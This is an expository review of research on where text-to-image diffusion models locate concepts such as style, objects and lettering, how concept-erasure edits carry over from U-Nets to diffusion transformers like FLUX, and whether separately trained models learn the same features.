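Researchers repeated one localization on several U-Net designs, and it did not hold in all of them. In 2023, Basu and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles a concept such as Van Gogh's style in many parts of its U-Net, but at only one place in its text encoder. A year later, Basu and colleagues tested newer models and could not find the text encoder location in two of them.

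### One place in the text encoder

In the 2023 study, Basu and colleagues used causal tracing, restoring one layer at a time, and judged which layers mattered by CLIP-Score, a measure of how well an image matches a caption. They set the score threshold by asking people whether the restored images were faithful to the captions, using ten prompts for each type of concept. They then applied the threshold to captions about objects, styles, colours and actions, including 560 for style.

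The U-Net layers that passed the test were scattered, but were densest in the upsampling part. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for the other types, and a cross-attention layer in the middle mattered only for actions. Most other cross-attention layers failed, and many of the layers that passed were residual or self-attention layers.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, whose text encoder has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. For all four types of concept, only the first attention layer restored the picture, at the last token of the concept's name. In GPT models, by contrast, Meng and colleagues had traced facts to MLPs in the middle layers.

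This layer may stand out partly because of how the test works. CLIP's text encoder passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the U-Net receives a vector for every token, so the tokens after a name also give the U-Net information about it. Restoring the name in the first layer makes the clean version available to those tokens in every layer that follows, whereas by a later layer they have already absorbed noise. An early layer could therefore do best in the test even if the model stores nothing there.

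Basu and colleagues used the location for an edit called DiffQuickFix, which changes only the output matrix *W* of the first attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, let *k* be the vector that reaches this matrix for "Van Gogh", and let *v* be the original matrix's output for a neutral replacement such as "painting". The new matrix minimizes

sum over edited concepts of |*Wk* − *v*|² + λ |*W* − *W*(old)|².

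The edit's objective has one term that makes the layer treat "Van Gogh" like "painting" and another that limits changes to everything else. A formula gives the exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP-Score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in any of the other 11 attention layers did not have the intended effect, which is good evidence that the location matters for editing.

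Although the first attention layer is a convenient place to disconnect a name from its concept, other words can still produce the concept. After Van Gogh was removed, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced his style. After the Eiffel Tower was replaced with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the U-Net keeps the concept.

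### The place disappears in newer models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP text encoder, with nearly twice as many layers. Basu and colleagues found the same single location there, the first attention layer at the last token of the name, and DiffQuickFix worked in their initial examples. They illustrate this with images but give no scores, so it is unclear how often the method works in version 2.1.

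The pattern did not hold in the next two models, SD-XL, which combines two CLIP text encoders, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, a language model trained on text alone. In the 2024 follow-up, Basu and colleagues found no single location in the text encoder of either model. When they traced the U-Net, they found a few scattered layers in SD-XL and no relevant layers in DeepFloyd. They associate the single location with models whose only text encoder is one CLIP encoder.

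This fits all four models, but SD-XL is weak evidence that the concept moved, because it has two text encoders. If a test restores a layer in only one, the other still gives the U-Net a noisy version of the name, so the image may not recover even if both encoders work like the one in early Stable Diffusion. Restoring the first attention layer in both at once would test this explanation. DeepFloyd is a better counterexample because it has only one encoder. But that encoder, T5, also differs from CLIP in size, in training, and in letting each token attend to later ones, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

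Tracing may also have failed in the U-Net because newer models have more layers, and each may contribute less. The U-Net has 70 layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 163 in DeepFloyd and 227 in SD-XL. If a concept depends on ten neighbouring layers that each contribute a little, restoring any one of them will hardly change the image. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with single MLPs in GPT-2 XL. Tracing therefore shows that no single layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net is enough to restore a concept, but a group of layers might be.

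### LocoGen removes the concept from a few layers at a time

For the newer models, Basu and colleagues developed LocoGen, the prompt-swapping method introduced earlier. To find where style enters, it works as follows.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting of a house".
2. Choose how many adjacent cross-attention layers to test together. With *M* layers and runs of *m*, there are *M* − *m* + 1 possible runs. For 16 layers and runs of two, that makes 15.
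3. For each run, generate images in which those layers receive the prompt without the concept and all the others receive the original prompt.
4. Compute the CLIP-Score between each image and the original prompt, and average it over the prompts.
5. Pick the run with the lowest average, where the concept has disappeared most completely.

The method handles objects the same way. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the second prompt contains the updated fact, and the method picks the run whose images best match that prompt.

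| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | varies by prompt | varies by prompt | varies by prompt |

Each number stands for a short run of layers, so small differences between models may not be meaningful. For example, if the numbers mark where runs of three begin, the runs at layers 6 and 8 both include layer 8. For DeepFloyd, the published examples use layers 6, 12 and 16 for only two artists' styles and two facts. A developer could therefore look up one layer for "style" in the other models, but would have to search again for each concept in DeepFloyd.

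In the published images, the concept visibly disappears when the chosen layers receive the other prompt. Basu and colleagues also edited these layers with LocoEdit, which rewrites their key and value matrices (the weights through which cross-attention reads the prompt). The edit is meant to make the layers respond to "Van Gogh" as they would to a neutral phrase. They show successful edits in the first four models in the table but none in DeepFloyd.

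LocoGen's results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 study, where cross-attention layers mostly failed the tracing test, because the two methods measure different things. Tracing tests whether one layer can bring back a concept after noise has removed it from the prompt, while LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when a few layers never receive it. A style may enter the image mainly through a short run of cross-attention layers, even though none of them can restore it alone.

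Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture and closely related weights, so style is very unlikely to have moved between them. Yet its reported location changed from scattered parts of the U-Net in one paper to a few cross-attention layers in another. A difference in method alone can produce a change this large. To show that a concept has moved, researchers need a single method that demonstrably works in both models and finds the concept in a different place in each.

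### A fine-tune and a retrained model

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator. Its concept locations all match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Basu and colleagues infer that architecture affects the locations more than fine-tuning data does.

One fine-tune is weak evidence for this. OpenJourney also inherited its parent's weights, so the match could come from those weights instead of the architecture. Its training data mainly taught it a new look and probably did little to change how it responds to "Van Gogh" or "R2D2". A better test would include fine-tunes that directly train the concepts being tested, such as one that teaches the model a different style for a famous artist's name.

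Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a more informative comparison because it has the same arrangement of 16 cross-attention layers as version 1.5, but its developers trained the U-Net from new random weights and used a different text encoder. Style stayed at layer 8, objects moved from 6 to 8, and facts moved from 6 to 7. Since the two models share no weights, the style result supports the idea that architecture constrains location. The shift for objects may be real, as LocoGen worked in both models, but it may also reflect nearly equal scores for two neighbouring runs.

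*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026), a method for copying the style of a reference picture, already relies on this kind of transfer. It uses the same choice of layers in versions 1.5 and 2.1 because both have the same 16 cross-attention layers. For SD-XL, it chooses again and mainly uses 20 layers in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image. The paper leaves a systematic analysis of the layers to future work. LocoGen's style layer in SD-XL is in the other half, but it was found for a different task, blocking an artist's name rather than adding a picture's style.

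### Where style enters SD-XL

Relative depth would have been a poor guide for predicting locations in SD-XL from those in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen located style at layer 8 of 16 and objects at layer 6. Those depths correspond to layers 35 and 26 of the 70 in SD-XL, but LocoGen located style at layer 45 and objects at layer 15.

For style, the layers match better when compared by which part of the U-Net they are in. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 have six cross-attention layers in the shrinking part, one in the middle and nine in the enlarging part. If we number them in the order the image passes through them, layer 8 is in the first group of cross-attention layers in the enlarging part. Layer 45 of SD-XL is in the corresponding group, but this is weak evidence because that group contains 30 of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers. The match fails for objects, because layer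 15 of SD-XL is in the shrinking part while layer 8 of version 2.1 is in the enlarging part.

Separate work supports LocoGen's finding about style. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SD-XL distilled to need only one to four denoising steps. SD-XL's cross-attention layers are grouped into 11 blocks, and they trained one autoencoder for each of the four blocks that affected the image most. They then generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, found the features that differed most between the two images, and transferred them from one image to the other. For changes of style, colour, material and background, most of the selected features came from block up.0.1. By the same numbering, this block contains layer 45.

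For objects, the methods give different locations. LocoGen's layer 15 is in the block down.2.1, but the features that Surkov and colleagues selected for changing objects came mostly from up.0.0, and few from down.2.1. They suggest that down.2.1 determines the overall composition and up.0.0 adds detail. If so, withholding a word from down.2.1 could keep the object out of the scene, while turning one animal into another mainly requires changing details. Objects may then have no single location, even within SD-XL.

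Prompt swaps also separated subject from background in *Abstract-LoRA* (2026). Giving one block of SD-XL a different prompt changed the subject but not the background, and changing the prompt in another block did the reverse. The published illustration uses a single scene, a woman taking a selfie, so it doesn't show how general the split is.

The dictionaries from SDXL Turbo also provide a direct test of transfer. Surkov and colleagues trained them only on one-step generation, but the dictionaries also reconstructed activations well when Turbo used four steps and when the original SD-XL used 20. Adding a feature to the original SD-XL also had recognizable effects on its images. But Turbo started from SD-XL's weights, so this resembles moving a dictionary between a base language model and its chat version, and it provides little evidence about models trained separately.

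### Lettering in DeepFloyd

DeepFloyd has at least one sharply located concept, the words that appear in a picture (for example, on a sign), although it had looked like the model where localization fails. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine these words. They generated an image from one prompt while replacing the keys and values of a single cross-attention layer with those from a prompt that specified a different word. They then used a text-recognition program to read the words in the image.

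Three of SD-XL's 70 layers (55, 56 and 57) stood out for lettering, but only one of DeepFloyd's 22 did (layer 17). Swapping layer 17 in DeepFloyd lowered the match with the original word from 0.55 to 0.26 and raised the match with the new word from 0.24 to 0.48, where 1 means all the letters agree. The rest of the image stayed close to the original. The layers are at similar relative depths, about 0.8 in SD-XL and 0.77 in DeepFloyd, even though the models use different text encoders.

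The lettering result rules out the idea that DeepFloyd's design spreads everything evenly over the network. Because lettering and style are different concepts, the result doesn't prove that tracing missed a similar place for style. Running the single-layer swap on artists' names in DeepFloyd would show whether style is more spread out than lettering or whether tracing was too insensitive to find where style is located.

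### Locations change while an image forms

Both tracing and LocoGen intervene at every denoising step and report one location for the whole process. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested whether a single location describes SD-XL well. Features from separately trained dictionaries can't be matched by index, so they trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 denoising steps and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had studied. Small adapters for each block and each step convert the activations into a common form.

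To locate a concept, the researchers compared prompts with and without it and ranked features by how much more active they were when it was present. For most concepts, down.2.1 had the largest share of this added activity, but its share generally fell as the image formed, while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, the leading features in down.2.1 were active early and then faded as others in up.0.1 became more active. The features that best represented a concept also changed within a block. In down.2.1, the overlap between each later step's top five features and the first step's fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

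This could explain part of the disagreement about objects, because a method that gives more weight to early steps would favour down.2.1, and one that gives more weight to late steps would favour the later blocks. But these results measure activity, not causal effect. Lei and Yao also trained the dictionary with a penalty that pushes the average features of different blocks towards each other, so some of the similarity between blocks comes from this penalty. The penalty doesn't explain why activity shifts from one block to another over time.

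Lei and Yao tested causal effects by subtracting a concept's top ten features in each block. On 142 prompts from a nudity benchmark, this reduced the number of images flagged by a detector from 59 to 1, and the remaining image showed only a bare foot. The best earlier method they compared left 16. Styles were much harder to remove. In the images they show, even subtracting 50 features per block generally weakened styles such as cyberpunk without eliminating them. They attribute this to styles being spread over many features for colour, lighting and texture.

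LocoGen, by contrast, can remove a style by changing the prompt that a few layers receive. The two results are compatible if the artist's name enters the model through a few layers and then activates many features. Blocking the name is enough when the prompt contains it, but a safeguard that has to recognize the style in the image would need to cover those features too.

SharedSAE covers only SD-XL, so it doesn't show whether other U-Nets have the same shift over time, but it does show how much a localization can vary within one model. When Lei and Yao repeated the search with different random seeds, the two sets of top ten features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.525, or about seven features in common. The one-step dictionaries from SDXL Turbo were more stable, at 0.737. If a later model's top ten shared seven features with SD-XL's, the three differences would not be evidence that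 the concept had moved.

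## Do locations and concept-removal methods carry over from U-Nets to diffusion transformers?

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers, but the same localization methods, with some adjustment, still find places that control a concept. These places differ from model to model, and several concept-removal tools lose much of their effect.

### Shared attention and a second text encoder

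In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors from the text encoder. Each layer multiplies them by one matrix to get keys, which determine how much attention each word gets, and by another to get values, which contain the information the layer takes from each word.

In the joint attention of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, words and image patches both supply keys and values, and attention updates both. Later blocks therefore receive text vectors that earlier blocks have modified. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that LocoGen's procedure, which feeds fresh encoder output into a chosen layer, doesn't suit these models.

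The text encoders also changed, with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 using T5 in addition to CLIP. T5's output for a prompt is about 18 times as large as CLIP's, and T5 tokens, unlike CLIP tokens, can attend to later tokens.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, tested whether this affects where in the prompt a concept sits. They set the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the words of the prompt removed Snoopy, and zeroing the end-of-text tokens worked better for nudity. In FLUX, neither approach reliably removed the concept. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to T5 spreading a concept over the whole prompt. Another possible reason is that FLUX also receives a summary vector of the prompt from CLIP by a separate route, and zeroing T5's tokens leaves that vector intact.

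PixArt-α is a useful comparison because it is a diffusion transformer that kept cross-attention. If a U-Net method works in PixArt-α but not in FLUX, the obstacle is probably FLUX's joint attention rather than the transformer architecture.

### Scoring each block by what the concept's words contribute

Zarei and colleagues wanted a localization method that would work in all of these designs. They assembled prompts for six categories: 1,108 artistic styles, 50 kinds of sexual or violent content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. They paired each prompt with a neutral version, such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert".

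For every block, they calculate how much each word adds to each image patch:

contribution of word *j* to patch *i* = length of [sum over heads *h* of *a*(*h*, *i*, *j*) × *v*(*h*, *j*) × *W*(*h*)].

- *a*(*h*, *i*, *j*) is the attention weight, the share of patch *i*'s attention that head *h* gives to word *j*.
- *v*(*h*, *j*) is the value vector that head *h* computes for the word.
- *W*(*h*) is the head's output matrix, which converts the value vector into a change to the patch.

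The value vector matters because a word can have a high attention weight and still contribute little to a patch. Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and a converted value vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 10. The first contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 2, but an attention map would rank the first word higher. Summing the heads before measuring the length also matters, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out.

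Zarei and colleagues score each block by averaging the contributions of the concept's words over patches, prompts and random seeds. They then pick the *K* blocks with the highest scores.

A high score shows only that the words changed the image vectors a lot in that block. The formula also doesn't divide by the length of the vector being changed, so it may favour blocks where all the numbers are large. To test causation, Zarei and colleagues swapped prompts as in LocoGen, using separate evaluation prompts. If the chosen blocks matter, Batman should disappear from the picture when those blocks receive the neutral prompt. They measured the effect with CLIP-Score, used a vision-language model to check whether the concept was visible, and used a separate similarity measure for artistic style.

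### Three transformers with three different maps

The procedure found influential blocks in PixArt (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10), a smaller generator that uses a language model as its text encoder. When Zarei and colleagues selected the top 40% of blocks for each concept, the same few blocks recurred in SANA. The selections in PixArt were more spread out, although some blocks still dominated.

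They conclude that SANA concentrates its knowledge in a narrow set of blocks. However, they selected the same number of blocks for every concept, so the counts show whether different concepts share blocks, not whether one concept needs only a few. The blocks selected most often in SANA might be those that respond most strongly to any prompt. Scoring an ordinary word such as "desert" in the same way would test this.

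The prompt swap gives better evidence about how many blocks a concept needs. In PixArt, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. PixArt probably learned these two styles much better than most of the others, and a style it reproduces only weakly may be easier to remove. The number of blocks could then partly measure how well the model learned a style.

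Another explanation, from Zarei and colleagues, is that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They grouped artists by how many blocks their styles needed and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work. The examples fit, since Patrick Caulfield's style, with its flat areas of colour, needs few blocks and Monet's needs many. But a language model that sees names sorted into groups can easily come up with a pattern. Ratings by people who didn't know the groups would be stronger evidence.

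In FLUX, the effect of swapping the prompt depended heavily on the category of concept. Swapping it in only two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, an effect the other two models did not consistently show. Landmarks and celebrities also faded much faster than animals as the number of swapped blocks grew.

The two-block result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the swap could affect more of the network in FLUX than in PixArt. In PixArt, every block reads the same encoder output, so a name withheld from one block is still available to the next. In FLUX, the swap overwrites the text stream, which each block passes to the next. Unless something restores the original text afterwards, later blocks will also receive the neutral version, so swapping one early block could keep the name from reaching most of the network.

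In PixArt, Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks, much as LocoGen does, and kept the run that removed style best. That run lowered CLIP-Score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six blocks with the highest contribution scores. The high-scoring blocks didn't have to be adjacent, so a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the best run. Ranking by score is a good shortcut, about 28 times faster in this model, but it misses some of the blocks that matter.

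The locations are precise enough to be useful for removing concepts. To remove the styles of 30 artists, Zarei and colleagues trained PixArt to treat each artist's name like "a painting", updating only five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as training all 28, disturbed other styles less, ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. They compared it only with full training, though, so five randomly chosen blocks might have had some of the same advantages.

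The same-method claim holds across all three transformers. A developer can't use one transformer's map in another, and the maps also vary by category and by artist within a single model.

### The layer that controls lettering

Staniszewski and colleagues tested their single-layer swap for lettering in images on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, as well as on the U-Nets SD-XL and DeepFloyd, which allows a direct comparison. To make the swap work with joint attention, they overwrote only the keys and values that come from the prompt and left the image's keys and values unchanged. This avoids most of the problem with the swap in FLUX, because the text vectors themselves continue to the next layer.

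| Model | Network | Layers that control lettering | Relative depth | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | U-Net | 55, 56 and 57 of 70 | about 0.8 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | U-Net | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Transformer | 10 of 24 | 0.42 | 0.23% |

The similar shares of parameters are less informative than they look, because the key and value matrices of one attention layer are a tiny part of any large generator. In Stable Diffusion 3, those matrices would make up about 0.23% of the parameters in almost any other layer too. It is more interesting that one layer out of 24 stands out at all. Its position could not have been predicted from the U-Nets, where the relative depths correspond to layer 18 or 19.

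Layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 also has less control than its counterpart in DeepFloyd. Swapping the layer blocked the original word about equally well in both models, roughly halving the match with it, but was less effective at writing the new word in Stable Diffusion 3. The match with the new word rose by 0.10 there (from 0.23 to 0.33), compared with a rise of 0.23 in DeepFloyd.

Results from a rival editing method, Prompt-to-prompt, support this. The method copies attention information from one run into another throughout the network. In Stable Diffusion 3, its original form scored only 0.31 for writing the intended word on simple signs, because the copied keys and values also contained the old image. When Staniszewski and colleagues restricted the copying to the text part, the score rose to 0.90. Their own single-layer edit preserved the rest of the picture better but scored only 0.68,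 so other layers must also contribute to lettering.

The single layer was enough to guard against offensive text in images. Staniszewski and colleagues gave the selected layers a harmless word in place of a toxic one, then ran a toxicity classifier on the text in the resulting images. The average toxicity score was 0.018 in both DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3. With a standard negative prompt, which tells the model what to leave out, the scores were 0.25 and 0.41, respectively. The safeguard carried over to Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, because the researchers repeated the search for the right layer in that model.

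### What keeps a U-Net erasure method from running on FLUX

Whether an erasure method can be moved at all depends on which parts of the model it refers to. ESD, a widely used method, refers only to the model's output. It trains the model so that, for a prompt naming the unwanted concept,

new prediction = *p*(no prompt) − γ × [*p*(concept) − *p*(no prompt)],

where *p* is the original model's prediction and γ sets the strength. FLUX predicts a direction of movement from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself, but the formula still applies. The developer only has to choose which weights to train.

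UCE calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers, so that an unwanted name produces the same output as a harmless one. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, explain that this calculation can't work inside FLUX, because the text reaching each inner block depends on the blocks before it. Following advice from UCE's developers, they instead edited two layers where the text vectors first enter the network. They could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 even this way, because that model combines its CLIP and T5 vectors before the corresponding layers. They also left out two other U-Net methods, Receler and STEREO, because the methods or their existing code didn't work on either transformer.

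T5 causes separate difficulties for erasure methods that use the text encoder to find words related to the target, either to remove them too or to protect them. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched T5's vocabulary for the nearest neighbours of "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl", so it used a language model and a dictionary of synonyms instead. A method called EAP decides what to protect by searching for adversarial prompts during training, but T5's output is so large that this search takes too much computation.

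Fan and colleagues found that FLUX still has a usable link between words and image regions. Zeroing the attention to "soccer" removed soccer from the picture. But the model still drew it when the word was misspelled as "soccerrs", which consists of different tokens that the edit didn't target.

In Grebe and colleagues' tests on FLUX, the partly ported version of UCE, which edits the model at the entrance, removed a cartoon character but hardly reduced nudity. It erased the character Stitch completely, and other characters remained recognizable in 95% of images, the best result of any method. Simple prompts such as "a photo of a naked person" produced nudity in 77 of 100 images before the edit and 73 after it. This makes sense if a character depends on its name, which an edit at the entrance can redirect, while many different words and contexts can lead to nudity.

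### The same erasure methods in three generators

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test by applying the same set of methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. They generated images from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted nudity with an automatic detector. The counts for the unedited models were 406, 460 and 351, respectively. The table shows how much each method reduced these counts.

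| Method | How it works | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | fine-tuning | 80% | 18% | 45% |
| Concept Ablation | fine-tuning | 34% | 19% | 40% |
| SPM | fine-tuning | 70% | 29% | 34% |
| UCE | calculated edit | 86% | 65% | 63% |
| RECE | calculated edit | 90% | 67% | 69% |
| SAFREE | changes activations | 86% | 64% | 77% |
| AdaVD | changes activations | 77% | 37% | 79% |
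| Uni-AdaVD | changes activations | 94% | 68% | 83% |

Every method did worse in FLUX than in the U-Net. ESD lost the most, even though it was one of the easiest to port. A method that runs on a new architecture without errors may therefore give a developer false confidence. The study's totals are smaller than the sums of its counts for individual body parts, possibly because the totals count images instead of detections, but the sums show a similarly sharp decline in ESD's performance.

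The change to a transformer can't be the whole explanation, because Concept Ablation and AdaVD did slightly better in Stable Diffusion 3, which is also a transformer, than in the U-Net. AdaVD lost half its effect only in FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX both use joint attention and a T5 text encoder, but FLUX is larger and also has single-stream blocks. These blocks mix text and image tokens so thoroughly that Zhou and colleagues did not apply their own method to them.

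That method, Uni-AdaVD, extends AdaVD and intervenes on value vectors in every architecture. To justify this choice, Zhou and colleagues swapped parts of FLUX's joint attention between a prompt about a cat and one about a dog. Swapping the values changed the animal, and swapping the keys had little effect. Uni-AdaVD then removes the unwanted concept from each text value vector *v*:

new *v* = *v* − δ × [(*t* · *v*) / (*t* · *t*)] × *t*,

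where *t* is the value vector for the concept. The factor δ is larger when *v* and *t* are more alike, with a threshold set separately for each layer. To build *t*, the method uses the last word of the concept's name for a character in CLIP, an average that runs up to the end-of-text token for nudity in CLIP, and an average over all the words in T5. The type of component therefore transfers, but the concept's representation and the layer thresholds need a new calculation for each model.

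Despite the cat and dog result, an erasure method can work without changing the values. Grebe and colleagues trained only the query and key matrices in FLUX, both for ESD and for their own method, GEM. After ESD, 56 of 100 simple prompts still produced nudity, compared with 10 after GEM. Since both methods trained the same matrices, the location can't explain why the ported ESD did so poorly.

GEM differs more in its training. It moves the model's prediction for an unwanted prompt towards the original model's prediction for a safe prompt and away from the original prediction for the unwanted one. It does this at several consecutive steps early in image formation, when the overall content is still taking shape.

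GEM also worked in Stable Diffusion 3, where it left Stitch recognizable in 2 of 100 images and other characters in 90%. But to achieve this, Grebe and colleagues cut the strength of the push to a tenth of its value for characters in FLUX, lowered the learning rate tenfold and trained for five times as many steps. EraseFlow, another method designed for newer generators, was very sensitive to the length of training in the same model. After 14 rounds, Stitch was still recognizable in about 77% of images. After 15, he was gone, but other characters were recognizable in only 31% of images.

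### Published results for FLUX disagree

Four papers tested some of the same methods on FLUX with I2P prompts. The table shows the reduction in nudity calculated from each paper's figures. It includes results from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) and results for EraseAnything, an earlier version of Fan and colleagues' method that was designed for FLUX.

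| Method | Fan and colleagues | Grebe and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16% or 48%, depending on version | 13% | 35% | 18% |
| UCE | 71% | 7% | 27% | 65% |
| EraseAnything | 67% | 12% | 41% | 73% |

UCE's reduction ranges from 7% to 71%, probably in part because each team applying it to FLUX had to decide what to edit in place of the missing cross-attention layers. Zhou and colleagues report results for UCE in Stable Diffusion 3, where Grebe and colleagues found no way to apply it. The stronger version also did more damage. In Fan and colleagues' tests, UCE raised a standard image-quality score from 21.3 to 30.7 (lower is better), while EraseAnything raised it only to 21.8.

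Differences in how the teams adapted UCE can't fully explain why their results differ, because the results for EraseAnything vary almost as much, and Grebe and colleagues used the checkpoint its developers released. The teams also used different subsets of I2P and counted detections differently. Grebe and colleagues report the share of images with any detection, so an image that goes from three exposed body parts to one doesn't count as an improvement.

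Comparing ESD's result on a U-Net in one paper with its result on FLUX in another would therefore give little evidence about transfer. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is more useful because one team ran every method with the same detector, but its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. ESD's weakness is the most consistent finding, as it did worse than EraseAnything in three of the papers and about equally badly in the fourth.

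### An edited text encoder that also works in FLUX

Lee and colleagues avoided the missing layers altogether by editing CLIP, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX share. Their method, HiRM, makes its changes in the same part of the encoder as DiffQuickFix. It trains only the first block, but chooses the changes by their effect on the last one. For prompts that contain the unwanted concept, the version that Lee and colleagues tested in FLUX minimizes

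average over tokens of |final vector − *c* × random direction|²,

where *c* sets the strength. The reason for separating the two is that early layers contain basic features that many concepts share. When Lee and colleagues instead pushed the first block's own output in random directions, nudity almost vanished from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but ordinary pictures no longer matched their captions well.

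They then put the edited encoder into FLUX without any further training. The table shows the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity.

| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 4.49% |
| Edited with DiffQuickFix | 2.02% | 4.44% |
| Edited with HiRM | 0.96% | 3.23% |

HiRM reduced nudity by 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but by only 28% in FLUX, where images still matched ordinary captions as well as they did before the edit. Lee and colleagues describe the FLUX result as a reduction of nearly 50%, which fits their tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards but not the tests with ordinary prompts that gave the 28% figure. DiffQuickFix's reduction fell from 89% to almost zero, even though it edits the same encoder as HiRM at nearly the same place.

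The gap between HiRM and DiffQuickFix may exist because FLUX uses only one summary vector from the end of CLIP and gets its information about individual words from T5. HiRM directly trains CLIP's final vectors, including the one from which FLUX gets its summary. DiffQuickFix changes how an early CLIP layer processes the concept's name. In early Stable Diffusion, the U-Net uses the resulting vectors for every word, so an edit could work well there and still barely change the summary vector.

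HiRM works as a safeguard in a new architecture, but this transfer is easier than it first appears because both generators use the same text encoder, with the same weights. Locations inside the encoder therefore carry over, just as they do between a language model and its fine-tune. The edit would not fit a generator with a different text encoder, such as PixArt or SANA.

The rest of the nudity in FLUX probably comes in through T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged. Adding HiRM to methods that edit the image network lowered the share of prompts that produced nudity, from 2.64% to 1.57% with EraseAnything and from 1.83% to 1.11% with Concept Ablation. Training T5 the same way as CLIP would show how much of the remaining nudity depends on T5.

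## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

Two models that start from different random weights can learn many of the same features, but neurons with the same index in the two models are unrelated, and a neuron in one model often has no close match anywhere in the other. How similar the models appear depends on whether researchers compare neurons, autoencoder features or whole activation spaces.

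Neuron numbers have no shared meaning between training runs, because renumbering a layer's neurons leaves the model's output unchanged. This property, called permutation symmetry, holds because an MLP's output is, apart from a constant, a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = sum over neurons *j* of (activation of neuron *j*) × (output vector of neuron *j*).

The model adds up the contributions of the neurons in a layer, so their order doesn't affect the result. A layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, which can be numbered in 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 equivalent ways. Training doesn't favour any of these, and the random starting weights largely determine which neuron ends up, for example, detecting commas.

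A comma detector could still form somewhere in every run, because the positions of commas help a model predict the next word. This is the idea behind universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features.

### Matching features and matching spaces

One way to test universality is to match individual neurons or autoencoder features in one model with those in another that activate on the same inputs. Another is to compare the geometry of the two activation spaces by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

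The geometry can match when no neurons do. Suppose two models represent three words with three neurons each:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| car | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| cup | (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

Each neuron in model A responds to one word, while each neuron in model B responds equally to two words and negatively to the third, so no neuron in B has a counterpart in A. But the distance between any two words is the same in both models, because B's activations are a rotation of A's.

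Two models can also learn the same features but arrange their directions differently. Both might have a feature for months and another for weekdays, each active on exactly the same tokens in both models, but the two directions could be almost parallel in one model and perpendicular in the other.

### Only a few percent of neurons match

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons under favourable conditions. They used five copies of GPT-2 Medium with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four. Each neuron's score was

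excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons).

The random mixtures come from approximately rotating a whole layer, which keeps the layer's information but destroys its individual neurons. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with its best match and 0.2 with the best random mixture, its excess correlation is 0.6. Subtracting the random-mixture correlation tests whether individual neurons match, and not just the information in the layer.

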